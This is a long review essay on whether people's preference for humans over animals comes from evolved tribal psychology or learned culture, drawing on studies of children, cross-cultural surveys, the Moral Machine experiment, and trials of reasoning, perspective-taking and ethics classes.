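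Jaquet describes tribalism as a process in which people notice which groups matter around them, use markers such as language or dress to work out who belongs, and then treat insiders and outsiders differently. They also come to believe that they owe outsiders less. The human-animal divide fits this process well, since it is obvious and almost everyone can easily tell who is human. People also deny that animals have sophisticated emotions, much as they do with human outsiders.

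The philosopher T. J. Kasperbauer, whose book *Subhuman* (2017) Jaquet draws on, adds that infants seem to recognise animals as a broad class before they distinguish species. He also argues that people treat apes differently from alligators because apes look more like members of human groups, and that this resemblance gives some animals a kind of partial membership.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In one of six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, British participants matched names with words for people or animals, and they linked French names with animal words more often than they did English names. Jaquet takes this as evidence that people see animals as outsiders. But the study shows how participants thought about the French, and they could have made the association because they had heard animal names used as insults, without seeing animals as a rival group.

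If people saw animals as a rival tribe, we would also expect some hostility that is hard to find. Jaquet cites an experiment in which participants randomly split into groups preferred a larger lead over the other group to more money for their own. If people regarded pigs this way, they should be willing to accept a loss to make pigs worse off. Most people instead dislike animal suffering but put up with it for the sake of meat. Their attitude to pigs seems closer to indifference than to rivalry, although they may feel something like enmity towards rats.

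### Three predictions

If speciesism comes from coalition psychology, it should appear early, follow cues about who is on whose side, and weaken when those cues change.

American children aged five to nine barely favoured one human over one dog, which is a problem for the first prediction. Jaquet cites evidence that infants prefer people who speak their own language, that three-year-olds in the United States and Taiwan prefer faces of their own race, and that young children in many cultures believe humans are not animals. He also cites a claim by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner that simply dividing people into two groups is enough to produce discrimination. Together, these findings imply that a five-year-old should clearly put humans first.

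Evolved traits can appear late in development, as beards and sexual attraction do, so a bias towards humans that emerges in adolescence could still have evolved. Coalitions may matter most when young people join adults in hunting and fighting. But preschoolers already favour their own group, so it is hard to see why they would not also favour humans over animals until adolescence.

A better reply is that children have the tendency but have not yet learned that humans and animals are on different sides. Animals in picture books talk and wear clothes. Children learn the division later by seeing how adults treat animals, much as Kurzban and colleagues think people learn to care about race. This reply keeps the theory but makes it mostly an account of learning, in which evolution supplies only a readiness to pick up whatever divisions a society uses.

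Comparing dogs with chimpanzees tests the second prediction. Chimpanzees are far closer to humans than dogs are, in both ancestry and appearance, yet the Polish children in the toy-train dilemmas favoured humans less when the animals were dogs than when they were chimpanzees. That counts against a bias based on evolutionary kinship or resemblance, but it fits an alliance account, because dogs live with people, guard their homes and take their side against strangers, while almost no child in Poland has any contact with chimpanzees.

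The evolutionary theory could explain almost any result. If people favour dogs, its defenders can say that dogs are allies, and if people favour chimpanzees, they can say that chimpanzees resemble us. Experiments with an invented extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, are a tougher test. Caviola and colleagues found that people put humans before monkeys far more often than before Atlans. The theory can explain this if clever Atlans could be allies. But describing Atlans as typically unintelligent, and so as poor allies, made little difference. Something about monkeys, or about the word "animal", seems to matter more than whether a creature could be an ally.

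Some evidence supports the third prediction, but none of it is decisive. *Solidarity with Animals* (Amiot and Bastian, 2017) reports eight studies in which people who felt more solidarity with animals had better attitudes to them and treated them better. However, fondness for animals could produce solidarity as easily as solidarity could produce fondness. *When Closing the Human-Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian and colleagues, 2012) found that how people frame the similarities between humans and animals affects how much moral concern they feel, even for marginalised humans.

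Competition also affects whether people favor humans. Discover's *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* describes experiments by the psychologist Daryl Cameron and colleagues, in which participants chose whether to respond with empathy or objectively. When they had to choose between humans and koalas, they chose humans. When the two appeared separately, participants tended to avoid empathy for humans but not for koalas. Coalition psychology would predict a stronger preference for humans when the two sides compete, but so would almost any theory that says people value humans more, because people are forced to reveal that preference only when they must choose.

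A more direct experiment would tell participants about two groups of monkeys with the same intelligence and capacity for pain. One group warns a village of approaching raiders, and the other lives in a distant forest. If alliances drive the bias, people should be much more willing to save the village monkeys over a human stranger than to save the forest monkeys. The researchers would also need a third group of monkeys that helps the village by accident, because people may be rewarding usefulness rather than alliance. Testing both children and adults would show whether children already respond to alliances with animals or learn to.

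### Does empathy stop at the human border?

Resemblance comes in degrees, so if people favour humans mainly because humans resemble their family and friends, their feelings for other species should weaken gradually as the resemblance does. Coalitions, however, usually have a border between members and outsiders.

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested how people's empathy and compassion vary across 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. They showed participants 22 pairs of photographs online. About half the participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they understood better, and the rest chose the one whose life they would spare first. The analysis covered 2,347 European adults. Each species' score is the share of its pairs in which people chose it.

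Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell steadily with divergence time, the time since a species and humans last shared an ancestor. This is 6.7 million years for chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion for plants. The decline stopped at around 600 million years, which roughly separates jawed vertebrates from lampreys, insects and more distant species, although the researchers warn that this estimate is imprecise. Compassion scores, from the question about sparing a life, followed a similar but shallower curve.

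Miralles and colleagues suggest that animal features such as eyes and limbs trigger responses that people evolved for dealing with one another. They compare this with birds that raise chicks of another species. On their account, concern for animals is partly misdirected concern for people, and natural selection need not have produced a separate attitude to species.

Some exceptions suggest that people consider more than resemblance when deciding which species to save. The tick received much less compassion than its empathy score would predict, which is unsurprising for a parasite, but the great white shark received relatively high compassion. So did the oak, although its empathy score was about as low as those of the other plants.

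The researchers found no break in empathy between humans and other animals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because humans were the only species on one side of the comparison. Also, the highest compassion score was 0.79, so when a human appeared in a pair, participants spared the other organism at least 21 percent of the time, even though it was sometimes a plant or a worm. American adults in the boat dilemmas saved the animal far less often, even when it was a dog. Participants in the online biodiversity survey were probably unusually fond of other species, or some of them did not take the question seriously.

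Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals because breeders may have shaped them to appeal to people. This was reasonable, but it removed dogs, the clearest exception to the pattern. They also acknowledge that they would need participants from outside the West, such as hunter-gatherers, before generalising to all humans. The project page at CNRS, the French national research centre, *Empathetic perception of other living beings*, lists a 2022 follow-up on autistic people. According to its title, their self-rated empathy towards living beings differs mostly for humans. If empathy for humans were only the top of a smooth scale, we might expect the difference to fade gradually down the scale. People may therefore respond to other humans partly through a separate ability.

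Empathy can decline gradually from one species to the next even if people draw a sharp line when choosing whom to rescue. A person may feel almost as much for a chimpanzee as for a stranger and still follow a rule that people come first. The gradual decline in empathy could have evolved, while the rule could be learned from culture. This would also explain why children, who seem not to have learned the rule, divide their choices so evenly.

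### Who is a typical animal?

Another test of the tribal account uses a theory about rival groups that belong to a larger one. If Germans and Italians both think of themselves as Europeans, some Germans may picture the typical European as much like a German. Psychologists call this ingroup projection. Between human groups it tends to go with prejudice, because it makes members of the other group look like poor examples of the larger group.

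*Why we detach from other animals* (Trenkenschuh and Landmann, 2026) applied the theory to humans and animals in a survey of 652 people and an experiment with 309. The larger group is the animal kingdom, and projection means attributing human traits to animals in general. People who projected more were less speciesist and justified meat-eating less, whereas they should have been more speciesist if animals were an outgroup like any other.

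A German who projects German traits onto Europeans is proud to be European and wants the label for his own group. But someone who thinks humans are superior usually doesn't want to be an animal, so he has no reason to claim that humans are typical animals. Attributing human traits to animals may instead be a way of bringing them closer to humans. Trenkenschuh and Landmann treat the relation between humans and animals as a special case of the theory, and their results are evidence against applying models of ethnic prejudice directly to species.

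The results do not show that projection reduces speciesism. People who already like animals may be more likely to see human traits in them. The experiment, which tried to change participants' views of how diverse the animal kingdom is, also produced inconsistent results.

### Can people outgrow an evolved bias?

Even if people inherit a readiness to exclude animals, they might overcome it. Writers whom Buchanan and Powell call evolutionary conservatives doubt this. They argue that humans evolved to care about relatives and cooperative partners, so human psychology cannot sustain moral ideals such as full animal rights.

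Buchanan and Powell reply that people already show animals more concern than this view allows. Many countries ban blood sports, restrict experiments on great apes, and spend money to reduce the fear and pain of animals at slaughter. Animals cannot repay this concern or threaten people who withhold it. An evolved habit of cooperating with useful partners therefore cannot explain these measures, so Buchanan and Powell conclude that the limits on human concern must be fairly loose.

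The philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to fit animals into an account based on cooperation by suggesting that domestication created a larger society that includes them. This is plausible for sheepdogs but less so for broiler chickens, which people raise by the billion and treat worse than many wild animals that do nothing for humans.

The laws show that people can care about animals without a strategic reason, but they aren't evidence that people can stop ranking humans higher. Someone can support a ban on dogfighting and still save one human over 100 dogs, and many of the Americans who chose to save the human presumably support such bans.

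Buchanan and Powell also propose that exclusion is a flexible response to conditions. People narrow their concern when life is harsh, or when they believe it is, and widen it when life is safe. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", which can erode if hardship returns. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that this concedes the conservatives' main point, because inclusion would then be least feasible in poor and violent places, where outsiders need it most.

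Sauer's objection is strong for conflicts between people, but it applies differently to animals. Rich countries generally eat more meat per person than poor ones, and much of it comes from factory farms. Prosperity has brought both anti-cruelty laws and industrial farming, so hardship can hardly be what keeps most people in rich countries from caring more about pigs. If Buchanan and Powell are right that security widens concern, something else, such as habit or the price of meat, must be limiting concern for animals.

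Sauer also points to evidence that concern for victims falls quickly as their number grows, so that people may feel less for two than for one. This may partly explain why so many adults choose to save one human over 100 dogs. It does not explain why children respond to the larger number more than adults do, unless children count the victims while adults go by feeling.

He proposes relying less on widening people's sympathies and more on institutions that work regardless of how people feel. A ban on small cages, for example, protects hens even if shoppers never think about them. But the ban will pass and survive the next election only if enough people care about hens, or are at least disgusted by the cages.

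## How much does the preference for humans vary between cultures and religions?

If people inherit a readiness to put humans first, some preference for humans should appear in every society, but if each society has to teach it, the preference could be strong in one place and weak in another. Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Europe, and studies done elsewhere mostly address simpler questions.

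### A car without brakes

The largest of these studies used the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 crashes, and in two of them the user chose whether the car would hit one to five people or the same number of dogs and cats. The people could include babies, doctors and criminals.

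For each preference, the researchers calculated the difference between how often users spared one kind of character and how often they spared the other. The difference was 0.49 between young and old, and larger between humans and pets. Every crash in the second comparison set humans against pets, so a difference of 0.49 would mean that users spared the humans about 75 percent of the time ((1 + 0.49) / 2). The true figure is therefore higher, which fits the boat dilemmas, where 85 percent of American adults saved one human over one dog. But users spared a lone dog more often than a lone criminal.

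Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 users by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with ties to France. Users in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than users in the other two.

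"Much weaker" is relative here, because the researchers compared clusters by how many standard deviations each country was from the average country. If every country's difference were between 0.5 and 0.65, a country at 0.5 would look extreme, even though its users would still spare the humans three times in four. Small samples also add noise. In a country with 101 users who each finished one session, the difference between humans and pets would be based on about 200 choices, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

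The users were also self-selected. Only 27 percent of those who gave their details were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American users to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, the order of the nine preferences hardly changed. This supports the results for the United States more than those for Pakistan or Indonesia. The site was available in ten languages, but not in Urdu, Hindi or Indonesian, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* noted that large parts of Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East did not take part.

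A more serious limit is that the only animals were dogs and cats. A user who finds dogs unclean will spare the humans more often than one who sleeps beside a dog, even if both value humans equally. The differences between clusters may therefore reflect attitudes to pets more than how much people value humans. An executive interviewed by PBS pointed out that cows are sacred in a few Asian countries, so a crash involving a cow might have produced different results across countries.

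### Humans, dogs, cattle and pigs in 14 countries

*International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare* (Sinclair, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers more species. The researchers surveyed 4,291 people in 14 countries, mostly face to face in public places, and asked them to rate the importance of the welfare of humans and of eight kinds of animal from 1 (extremely unimportant) to 7 (extremely important). The table gives the average ratings for ten of the countries.

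| Country | Humans | Dogs | Cattle | Pigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 6.60 | 6.89 | 6.62 | 6.46 |
| Brazil | 6.64 | 6.72 | 6.59 | 6.56 |
| United States | 6.08 | 5.98 | 5.53 | 5.54 |
| Philippines | 6.61 | 6.47 | 6.14 | 6.15 |
| China | 6.74 | 6.13 | 5.82 | 5.67 |
| India | 6.32 | 6.17 | 6.14 | 5.70 |
| Thailand | 6.72 | 6.41 | 6.19 | 6.11 |
| Bangladesh | 6.70 | 5.72 | 6.09 | 5.05 |
| Sudan | 6.19 | 5.11 | 5.50 | 4.19 |
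| Pakistan | 6.54 | 4.15 | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Humans came first in 11 of the 14 countries, and dogs came first in Chile, Brazil and Australia. Chile and Brazil are in the cluster where Moral Machine users had the weakest preference for humans over pets, while Pakistan, which rated dogs lowest, is in the Eastern cluster. This supports the suspicion that feelings about dogs explain much of the difference between clusters.

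The Chilean ratings do not show whether people there would save a dog over a person, because someone can call the welfare of both extremely important and still firmly put one first. Americans rated humans only 0.10 points above dogs, yet in the boat study most American adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs. Some people may also have rated dogs highly because they think dogs need more protection than people do. In Brazil, the researchers recruited participants through an Instagram advertisement for research on "the relationship between people and animals", which probably attracted animal lovers.

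The gap between humans and dogs tended to be smaller in more developed countries. Among 13 countries, the United Nations' Human Development Index accounted for 37 percent of the variation. Sinclair and colleagues excluded Pakistan from this calculation because it was so far from the pattern, and attributed its low rating for dogs to religion. Prosperity may make it easier for people to care about animals, or it may change how dogs live, from guarding houses and roaming streets to sleeping indoors.

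In some countries, farm animals ranked above pets. In Bangladesh, 82.5 percent of participants said that the welfare of farmed animals was important to them, compared with 72.3 percent for companion animals. The gap was the same size in Sudan. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that people who depend on a few animals, and may know them individually, appreciate them more. These results complicate the idea that people value an animal less if they treat it as food. In Pakistan, where people eat cattle, participants rated the welfare of cattle almost as highly as that of humans. They rated the welfare of pigs, which Islam forbids them to eat, far lower.

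### Is there a common yardstick?

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently, so researchers want a questionnaire that means the same thing everywhere. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) gave 6,665 students at 41 universities the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures how wide a person's moral circle is. The number of countries is given as 36 in the title and 39 in the text.

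Scores could range from 0 to 90 and averaged 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Country accounted for about 4 percent of the variation, so country averages were typically within about 2.6 points of the overall average (√.04 × 13.2). Students from the same country differed from one another far more than countries did. Within countries, students who trusted other people more had wider moral circles, and those who saw a larger gap between rich and poor had narrower ones. Official figures for income inequality did not predict scores.

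This is weak evidence about the preference for humans, because only two of the ten categories on the scale are animals, and Kirkland and colleagues analysed only the total score. University students from different countries are probably also more alike than the general populations of those countries.

A survey of 20,996 people in 23 countries asked about speciesism. Faunalytics, an animal advocacy organisation, summarises it in *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors*. The researchers classed eight countries as Eastern and 14 as Western, and left Russia out of both groups. People in the Eastern countries agreed more strongly with statements such as "Humans should be allowed to use farm animals as we want". They were also less likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions, and this, rather than the weight they give to species itself, may explain some of the difference.

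The East and the West differed more in their average level of speciesism than in which people were more speciesist. Women were less speciesist in both groups, and so were people with more liberal views, by about the same amount in the East as in the West. The link between politics and speciesism is therefore less likely to be only a product of American party politics. Age made no meaningful difference in either group. The survey did not cover Africa or the Middle East, and its samples did not fully represent the countries it did cover.

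Average speciesism scores can be compared between countries only if people with the same attitude would get the same score in each. A scale can give consistent answers within each country and still score people in one of them higher for the same attitude. Northrope and Ruby (2024), in *Speciesism and Perceptions of Animal Farming Practices as Predictors of Meat Consumption*, found this problem when they gave the Speciesism Scale to 341 people in Australia and 193 in Hong Kong. Answers were consistent in both places (alpha .76 and .82), but the averages were not safely comparable. Meat-eaters scored 3.17 in Australia and 3.05 in Hong Kong, which doesn't show whether their attitudes were equally strong.

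Comparing what the scores predict in each place is safer. In Australia, people with higher scores ate red meat on more days (a standardized coefficient of .41), while in Hong Kong the link was much weaker and could be due to chance (.14). The links for poultry were similar (.28 in Australia and .22 in Hong Kong). Northrope and Ruby cite earlier work which found that what friends and family ate mattered more to people's willingness to eat an animal in Hong Kong and India than in North America. If people eat what their relatives eat, their own opinion of animals will have less influence on their diet. But the Australian participants were much older (59 on average, against 34) and 87 percent of them were women, so culture is only one possible explanation.

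### Do believers follow doctrine?

The major religions disagree about how humans should treat animals, but they generally give humans a special place. In the Book of Genesis, God grants humans dominion over every living thing. Some Christians take this as permission to use animals, and others as a duty to look after them, which they call stewardship. The Qur'an describes animals as communities like human ones and allows people to eat most of them.

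Hindus, Jains and Buddhists share an ideal of non-violence towards living beings (*ahimsa* in Sanskrit). Many Hindus don't eat beef, some Jain monks sweep the ground as they walk to avoid stepping on insects, and the first Buddhist precept is to refrain from killing. These traditions also hold that one may be reborn as an animal or a human. They usually consider a human birth better because it offers the best chance of liberation from the cycle of rebirth. Someone can therefore refuse to harm a cow and still think that humans rank higher.

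The welfare ratings collected by Sinclair and colleagues do not fit well with religious doctrine, which would lead Buddhists and Hindus to separate humans from animals less than Christians do. The Thai sample, which was 93 percent Buddhist, rated humans 0.61 points above pigs, while the gap was only 0.46 in the Filipino sample, which was 93 percent Christian. In India, where 86 percent of participants were Hindu, cattle scored 6.14, slightly less than in Pakistan, where people eat beef. These differences are small, and people may use the rating scale differently, but if the sacredness of cows strongly affected answers about welfare, the effect should have been easy to see.

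Doctrine does seem to affect particular beliefs and habits. In Thailand, 86 percent of participants agreed that fish have emotions, compared with 62 percent in the United States. In the 23-country survey, Indians found it harder than others to justify eating animals, which Faunalytics attributes to religious vegetarianism. Religion may influence what people eat and which animals they spare without changing their view of who matters most.

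The clearest effect of religion is on the ranking of animals. Muslims in the 14 countries gave pigs an average of 3.76 and dogs 4.94, lower averages than followers of any other religion with a sizeable sample gave. Islamic law forbids pork, and some Islamic traditions warn against contact with dogs. But these rules do not seem to lower concern for animals in general. In Pakistan, 95 percent of participants said the welfare of farmed animals was important to them, one of the highest figures anywhere.

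Sinclair and colleagues caution against explaining attitudes by religion alone. They cite Malaysia, a mostly Muslim country where participants rated dogs highly (6.19), but only 32 percent of those participants were Muslim. The contrast between Pakistan, Sudan and Bangladesh is a better example, because more than 90 percent of each sample was Muslim, yet the ratings for dogs were 4.15, 5.11 and 5.72. Local custom must explain much of this difference.

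Comparing religious with less religious people is more informative than comparing countries, which also differ in wealth and farming. Among the 492,921 Moral Machine users who completed a survey about themselves, religious users were slightly more inclined to spare humans. Awad and colleagues call this one of the most notable individual differences but consider it too small to matter much, and both very religious and non-religious users favoured humans. In Jaeger's European survey, religious people were also somewhat more likely to agree that humans should rule over nature. Polish adults, despite their country's Catholic tradition, saved one human over one dog about as often as American adults did. Religious belief may strengthen the preference a little, but non-religious people have most of it too.

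### Children who live with animals

Wilks and Caviola proposed testing children from communities that treat animals differently. Nobody seems to have done this, but one large study compares what rural and urban children believe about animal minds. According to Faunalytics' *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds*, community members interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities across 15 countries, including China, India, Japan, Namibia, Peru, Syria and Zambia.

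*How people see animals* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that most people of all ages thought animals can think and feel, but that their thinking is fundamentally different from human thinking. Opinions varied more about whether animals' emotions resemble human ones. The belief that human thought is unique appeared early and changed little with age. Karri Neldner, who led the study with Katja Liebal and Daniel Haun, argues that people can use this belief to justify using animals for food, medicine or entertainment.

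Believing that humans are cleverer can hardly be enough by itself to make people put humans first, since the young American children who barely favoured humans over dogs believed it too. People may learn as they grow up to treat the difference in intelligence as a reason to favour humans.

Rural children and adolescents were less likely than urban ones to attribute thoughts and feelings to animals. The researchers suggest that city children see more animals that talk and wear clothes in books and films, while rural children meet animals that are dangerous, destructive or kept for meat. If so, city life may partly explain the wide moral circle of American five-year-olds.

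The psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how children reason about biology. They taught children that one creature, such as a human or a dog, had an unfamiliar internal part, and asked which others would have it too. American city children tended to generalise more readily from humans to dogs than from dogs to humans, as if humans were the standard example of an animal. Menominee children, who belong to a Native American people in Wisconsin and grow up in closer contact with nature, showed little sign of this. Human-centred reasoning is therefore not a stage that all children pass through. But the task tested beliefs about bodies, not moral worth, and a child who sees humans as one animal among many may still choose to save a human before another animal.

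These findings are compatible with the suggestion that people who live close to farm animals value them more, if rural people value cattle highly for reasons other than the animals' mental abilities. A herder's family depends on its cows and knows each of them, and it can worry about their welfare without thinking that they reason or grieve. Such value would not protect an animal that is useless to people, and it would not necessarily lead anyone to save a cow before a stranger.

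### A shared direction and local rankings

Adults on average put humans first in nearly every comparison. They did so in all three clusters of the Moral Machine, in Poland and Spain, and in 11 of the 14 countries that Sinclair and colleagues surveyed. The exceptions were Chile, Brazil and Australia, where welfare ratings favored animals, but those ratings did not require a choice. Evidence is most limited for people who rarely use the internet and for communities that live by herding or hunting, where it would be most useful.

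The shared tendency to favour humans could come from an evolved bias or from all societies teaching it. The exceptions do not clearly support either explanation, since an evolved preference could be weak enough for affection for an animal to outweigh it.

The strength of the preference varies more, although nobody has measured it the same way in enough places to say how much. Some cultural variation would not be surprising, since children in different countries also develop different views about what they owe to human strangers.

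Countries differ more in which animals they value than in how much they value humans. Across the 14 countries, average ratings for the importance of human welfare differed by at most 0.66 points, from 6.08 in the United States to 6.74 in China. Ratings for cattle differed by up to 1.12 points, those for dogs by 2.74 and those for pigs by 4.23, from 2.33 in Pakistan to 6.56 in Brazil. The ratings for humans had less room to differ because they were all close to the top of the scale, but the ratings for cattle were nearly as high. Pigs have much the same minds in Pakistan as in Brazil, so most of the 4.23-point difference must come from attitudes people learned from those around them.

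## Does reflection or new information weaken the preference for humans?

American adults favoured humans more when asked to reason than when asked to follow their feelings. Reasoning might have been expected to weaken the preference, because people who learned it from others might drop it once they thought it through, and because Singer and other philosophers who oppose speciesism rely on rational argument.

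### Feeling and reasoning

Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, ran three main experiments online. Half of the participants first read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and were asked to rely on emotion in their answers. The other half read the same message about reason. Some participants then chose between humans and animals, and others between dogs and other animals.

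In one experiment, participants said whom they would save on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant flipping a coin. In another, they said how they would divide $100 between two charities. The last experiment combined questions about saving lives, helping the injured and giving to charity, again on a seven-point scale. Higher numbers in the table favour humans, or favour dogs where the choice involved no humans. The last column gives the effect of reasoning in standard deviations (*d*).

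| Task | Choice | Relying on emotion | Relying on reason | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving one (660 people) | Human or clever chimpanzee | 5.97 | 6.42 | +0.32 |
| Saving one (660 people) | Dog or pig | 6.15 | 5.23 | −0.64 |
| Dividing $100 (508 people) | Humans or animals | $55 | $73 | +0.66 |
| Dividing $100 (508 people) | Dogs or pigs | $74 | $63 | −0.51 |
| Combined questions (435 people) | Humans or other animals | 5.70 | 6.17 | +0.35 |
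| Combined questions (435 people) | Dogs or other animals | 5.16 | 4.29 | −0.60 |

Reasoning strengthened the preference for humans and weakened the preference for dogs in every experiment. In a supplementary study that added a group with no instructions, people told to rely on reason favoured humans more than that group did, and people told to rely on emotion favoured them less. But even adults who relied on emotion strongly favoured a human over a highly intelligent chimpanzee, far from the even balance that young American children showed in the boat dilemmas.

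Caviola and Capraro think that people who rely on emotion favour the animals they like, while people who reason favour those they believe have higher moral status. In the charity experiment, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans mattered more. They liked dogs much more than pigs but thought dogs mattered only slightly more. Among participants who relied on reason, each extra point of moral status went with about $9 more for that group, and each extra point of liking with less than $4 more. Among those who relied on emotion, an extra point of moral status went with about $4 more, and an extra point of liking with about $11 more.

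This explains the results for dogs better than the results for humans. In the last experiment, participants liked humans more than chimpanzees, elephants and pigs (5.45, where 4 meant equally), and the gap in moral status was almost the same (5.61). Relying on one rather than the other should therefore have made little difference, yet reasoning still strengthened the preference for humans.

Caviola and Capraro acknowledge that participants may also have answered as they thought a rational or an emotional person would. They dropped participants whose account of how they had decided did not match the instructions, which could exaggerate the effect. In another supplementary study, people who were not told how to decide favoured humans more if they said they had relied on reason than if they said they had relied on emotion. Dropping people who ignored the instructions therefore removes from the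 reasoning group some people who are more inclined to favour animals. These exclusions are probably not the main cause of the effect, because it was about as large in the last experiment, which lost only 7 percent of its participants, as in the first, which lost 18 percent.

Reasoning may not strengthen the preference for humans everywhere. Broncel, Trojan and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism*, asked 499 Poles to divide money between charities for humans, dogs, bears, fish and rats. As in the United States, people who relied on reason favoured dogs over other animals less than those who relied on emotion, but they did not favour humans over animals any more strongly. With 111 people in the reasoning group and 136 in the emotion group, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the one in the American charity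 experiment.

However, the Polish sample was unusual. Eighty-two percent were women, 97 percent had owned a pet, and on average they gave slightly more to dogs than to humans. Fewer than half of the people asked to reason (111 of 248) said that reason had guided them, and the researchers left the rest out of the analysis. There is now evidence from two countries that reasoning weakens the preference for dogs, but from only one that it strengthens the preference for humans.

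### Changing how people see animals

Asking people to reason does not give them new information. Other researchers have tried to change how people see animals, partly because taking the other side's perspective can reduce prejudice against people, and many believe that prejudice against animals works the same way.

Likening animals to humans is one of the simplest ways to try to weaken the preference for humans. Bastian et al. asked 109 Canadian students to write an essay on how animals are similar to humans, how humans are similar to animals, or how telephones are similar to computers. The students then marked which animals they felt obliged to show concern for and rated 20 statements about the treatment of animals. Those who compared animals to humans marked 14.6 animals on average, while the other two groups marked about 11. The students who compared animals to humans also scored lower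 on speciesism, with 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.61 for those who compared humans to animals and 2.54 for those who wrote about telephones.

The direction of the comparison probably matters because people know much more about humans than about animals. When they start from animals, most of what comes to mind, such as hunger and fear, is also true of humans. When they start from humans, they think of language, cities and other things animals lack. In two smaller Australian studies by the same researchers, students who compared animals to humans also credited a cow or sheep with more feeling. Bastian et al. mention an Australian advertisement that gave viewers a reason to eat animals by likening humans to them. In it, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and called eating red meat an instinct.

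The effect on speciesism was fairly large (*d* = 0.74 compared with the telephone group), but the students answered immediately after writing, and the researchers measured neither behaviour nor how long the change lasted. The two essay titles about animals also concern the same facts. If swapping two words changes someone's answer, the cause is what she happens to be thinking about, and her earlier view may return once she thinks about something else. Participants' rank order on the Speciesism Scale barely changed over four weeks, even though they must have often encountered animals and meat in that time.

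Videos have changed people's intentions more reliably than their attitudes. In two experiments with 630 people in total, some participants watched videos of drawings that reversed the roles of humans and animals, such as a crocodile carrying a handbag made of human skin. These participants expressed stronger intentions to stop harming animals than people who had watched nothing. But they scored no lower on the Speciesism Scale, and they were no more likely to sign a petition for animal rights.

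*Towards sustainability by reducing speciesism* (2025) reports a more elaborate attempt, with 603 participants in one study and 600 in another. According to Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes*, participants in the full version watched a video of farming and other industries and imagined being the animals. They then took a test and received a made-up result that they were biased towards harming animals. In the first study, participants' intentions changed but their speciesism did not. In the second, speciesism fell slightly, and a week later participants reported cutting their consumption of animal products by about 16 percent more than the control group. They reported eating less meat and dairy, but their egg consumption did not change.

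This is the best evidence that such methods change behaviour, but it relies on self-reports after one week. The control group did nothing, so the other participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The made-up test result is also a poor model of better-informed reflection, since it gave people a false belief about themselves. The made-up result may not have mattered much, though, because the version without it worked about as well in the first study.

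Feeling seems to have contributed more to the change than knowledge did. In the second study, imagining the animals' perspective and a sense of injustice helped explain the change, while awareness of how people treat animals did not. Isfort (2024), in *Changing Misconceptions about Animals*, showed some of 241 participants a video correcting false beliefs about animals' abilities and found no significant difference between them and the rest. This is not very surprising, because most adults put humans first even when an animal is as clever as the human, so correcting beliefs about animal minds can remove only part of the preference.

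Feeling for animals can also have the opposite effect. According to *Facilitating perspective-taking with animals in human decision-making*, people who find another's suffering upsetting may turn away from it to spare themselves. Someone who imagines life in a pig shed might stop eating pork, or might stop thinking about the pigs. Imagining something pleasant may avoid this problem. *Man's best friend(s)* cites earlier experiments in which imagining friendly contact with one animal made people more willing to help animals in general, although they again expressed only an intention.

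### Lessons on the ethics of eating meat

A university class gives people arguments and more time to consider them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, and the other read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to the poor instead of buying luxuries. Each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes and could also watch a video. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the students who read Rachels would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

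About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made on campus, mostly without knowing that their purchases would be studied. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and did not change in the other group.

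In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students studied Rachels's argument, and about half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The researchers compared the participants' purchases with those of students who had not taken the courses.

| Experiment | Students | Purchases with meat before | Purchases with meat after |
|---|---|---|---|
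| First | Studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| First | Studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second | Studied meat, saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| Second | Studied meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| Second | Did not take the courses | 52% | 53% |

The argument alone can clearly change what students say about meat, but the evidence that it changes what they buy is much weaker. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the film made no difference to this. Without the film, the fall in meat purchases of at least $4.99 could easily be due to chance, although the fall from 30 to 25 percent across purchases of all sizes was just large enough to be statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, fewer than half as many as they had planned for.

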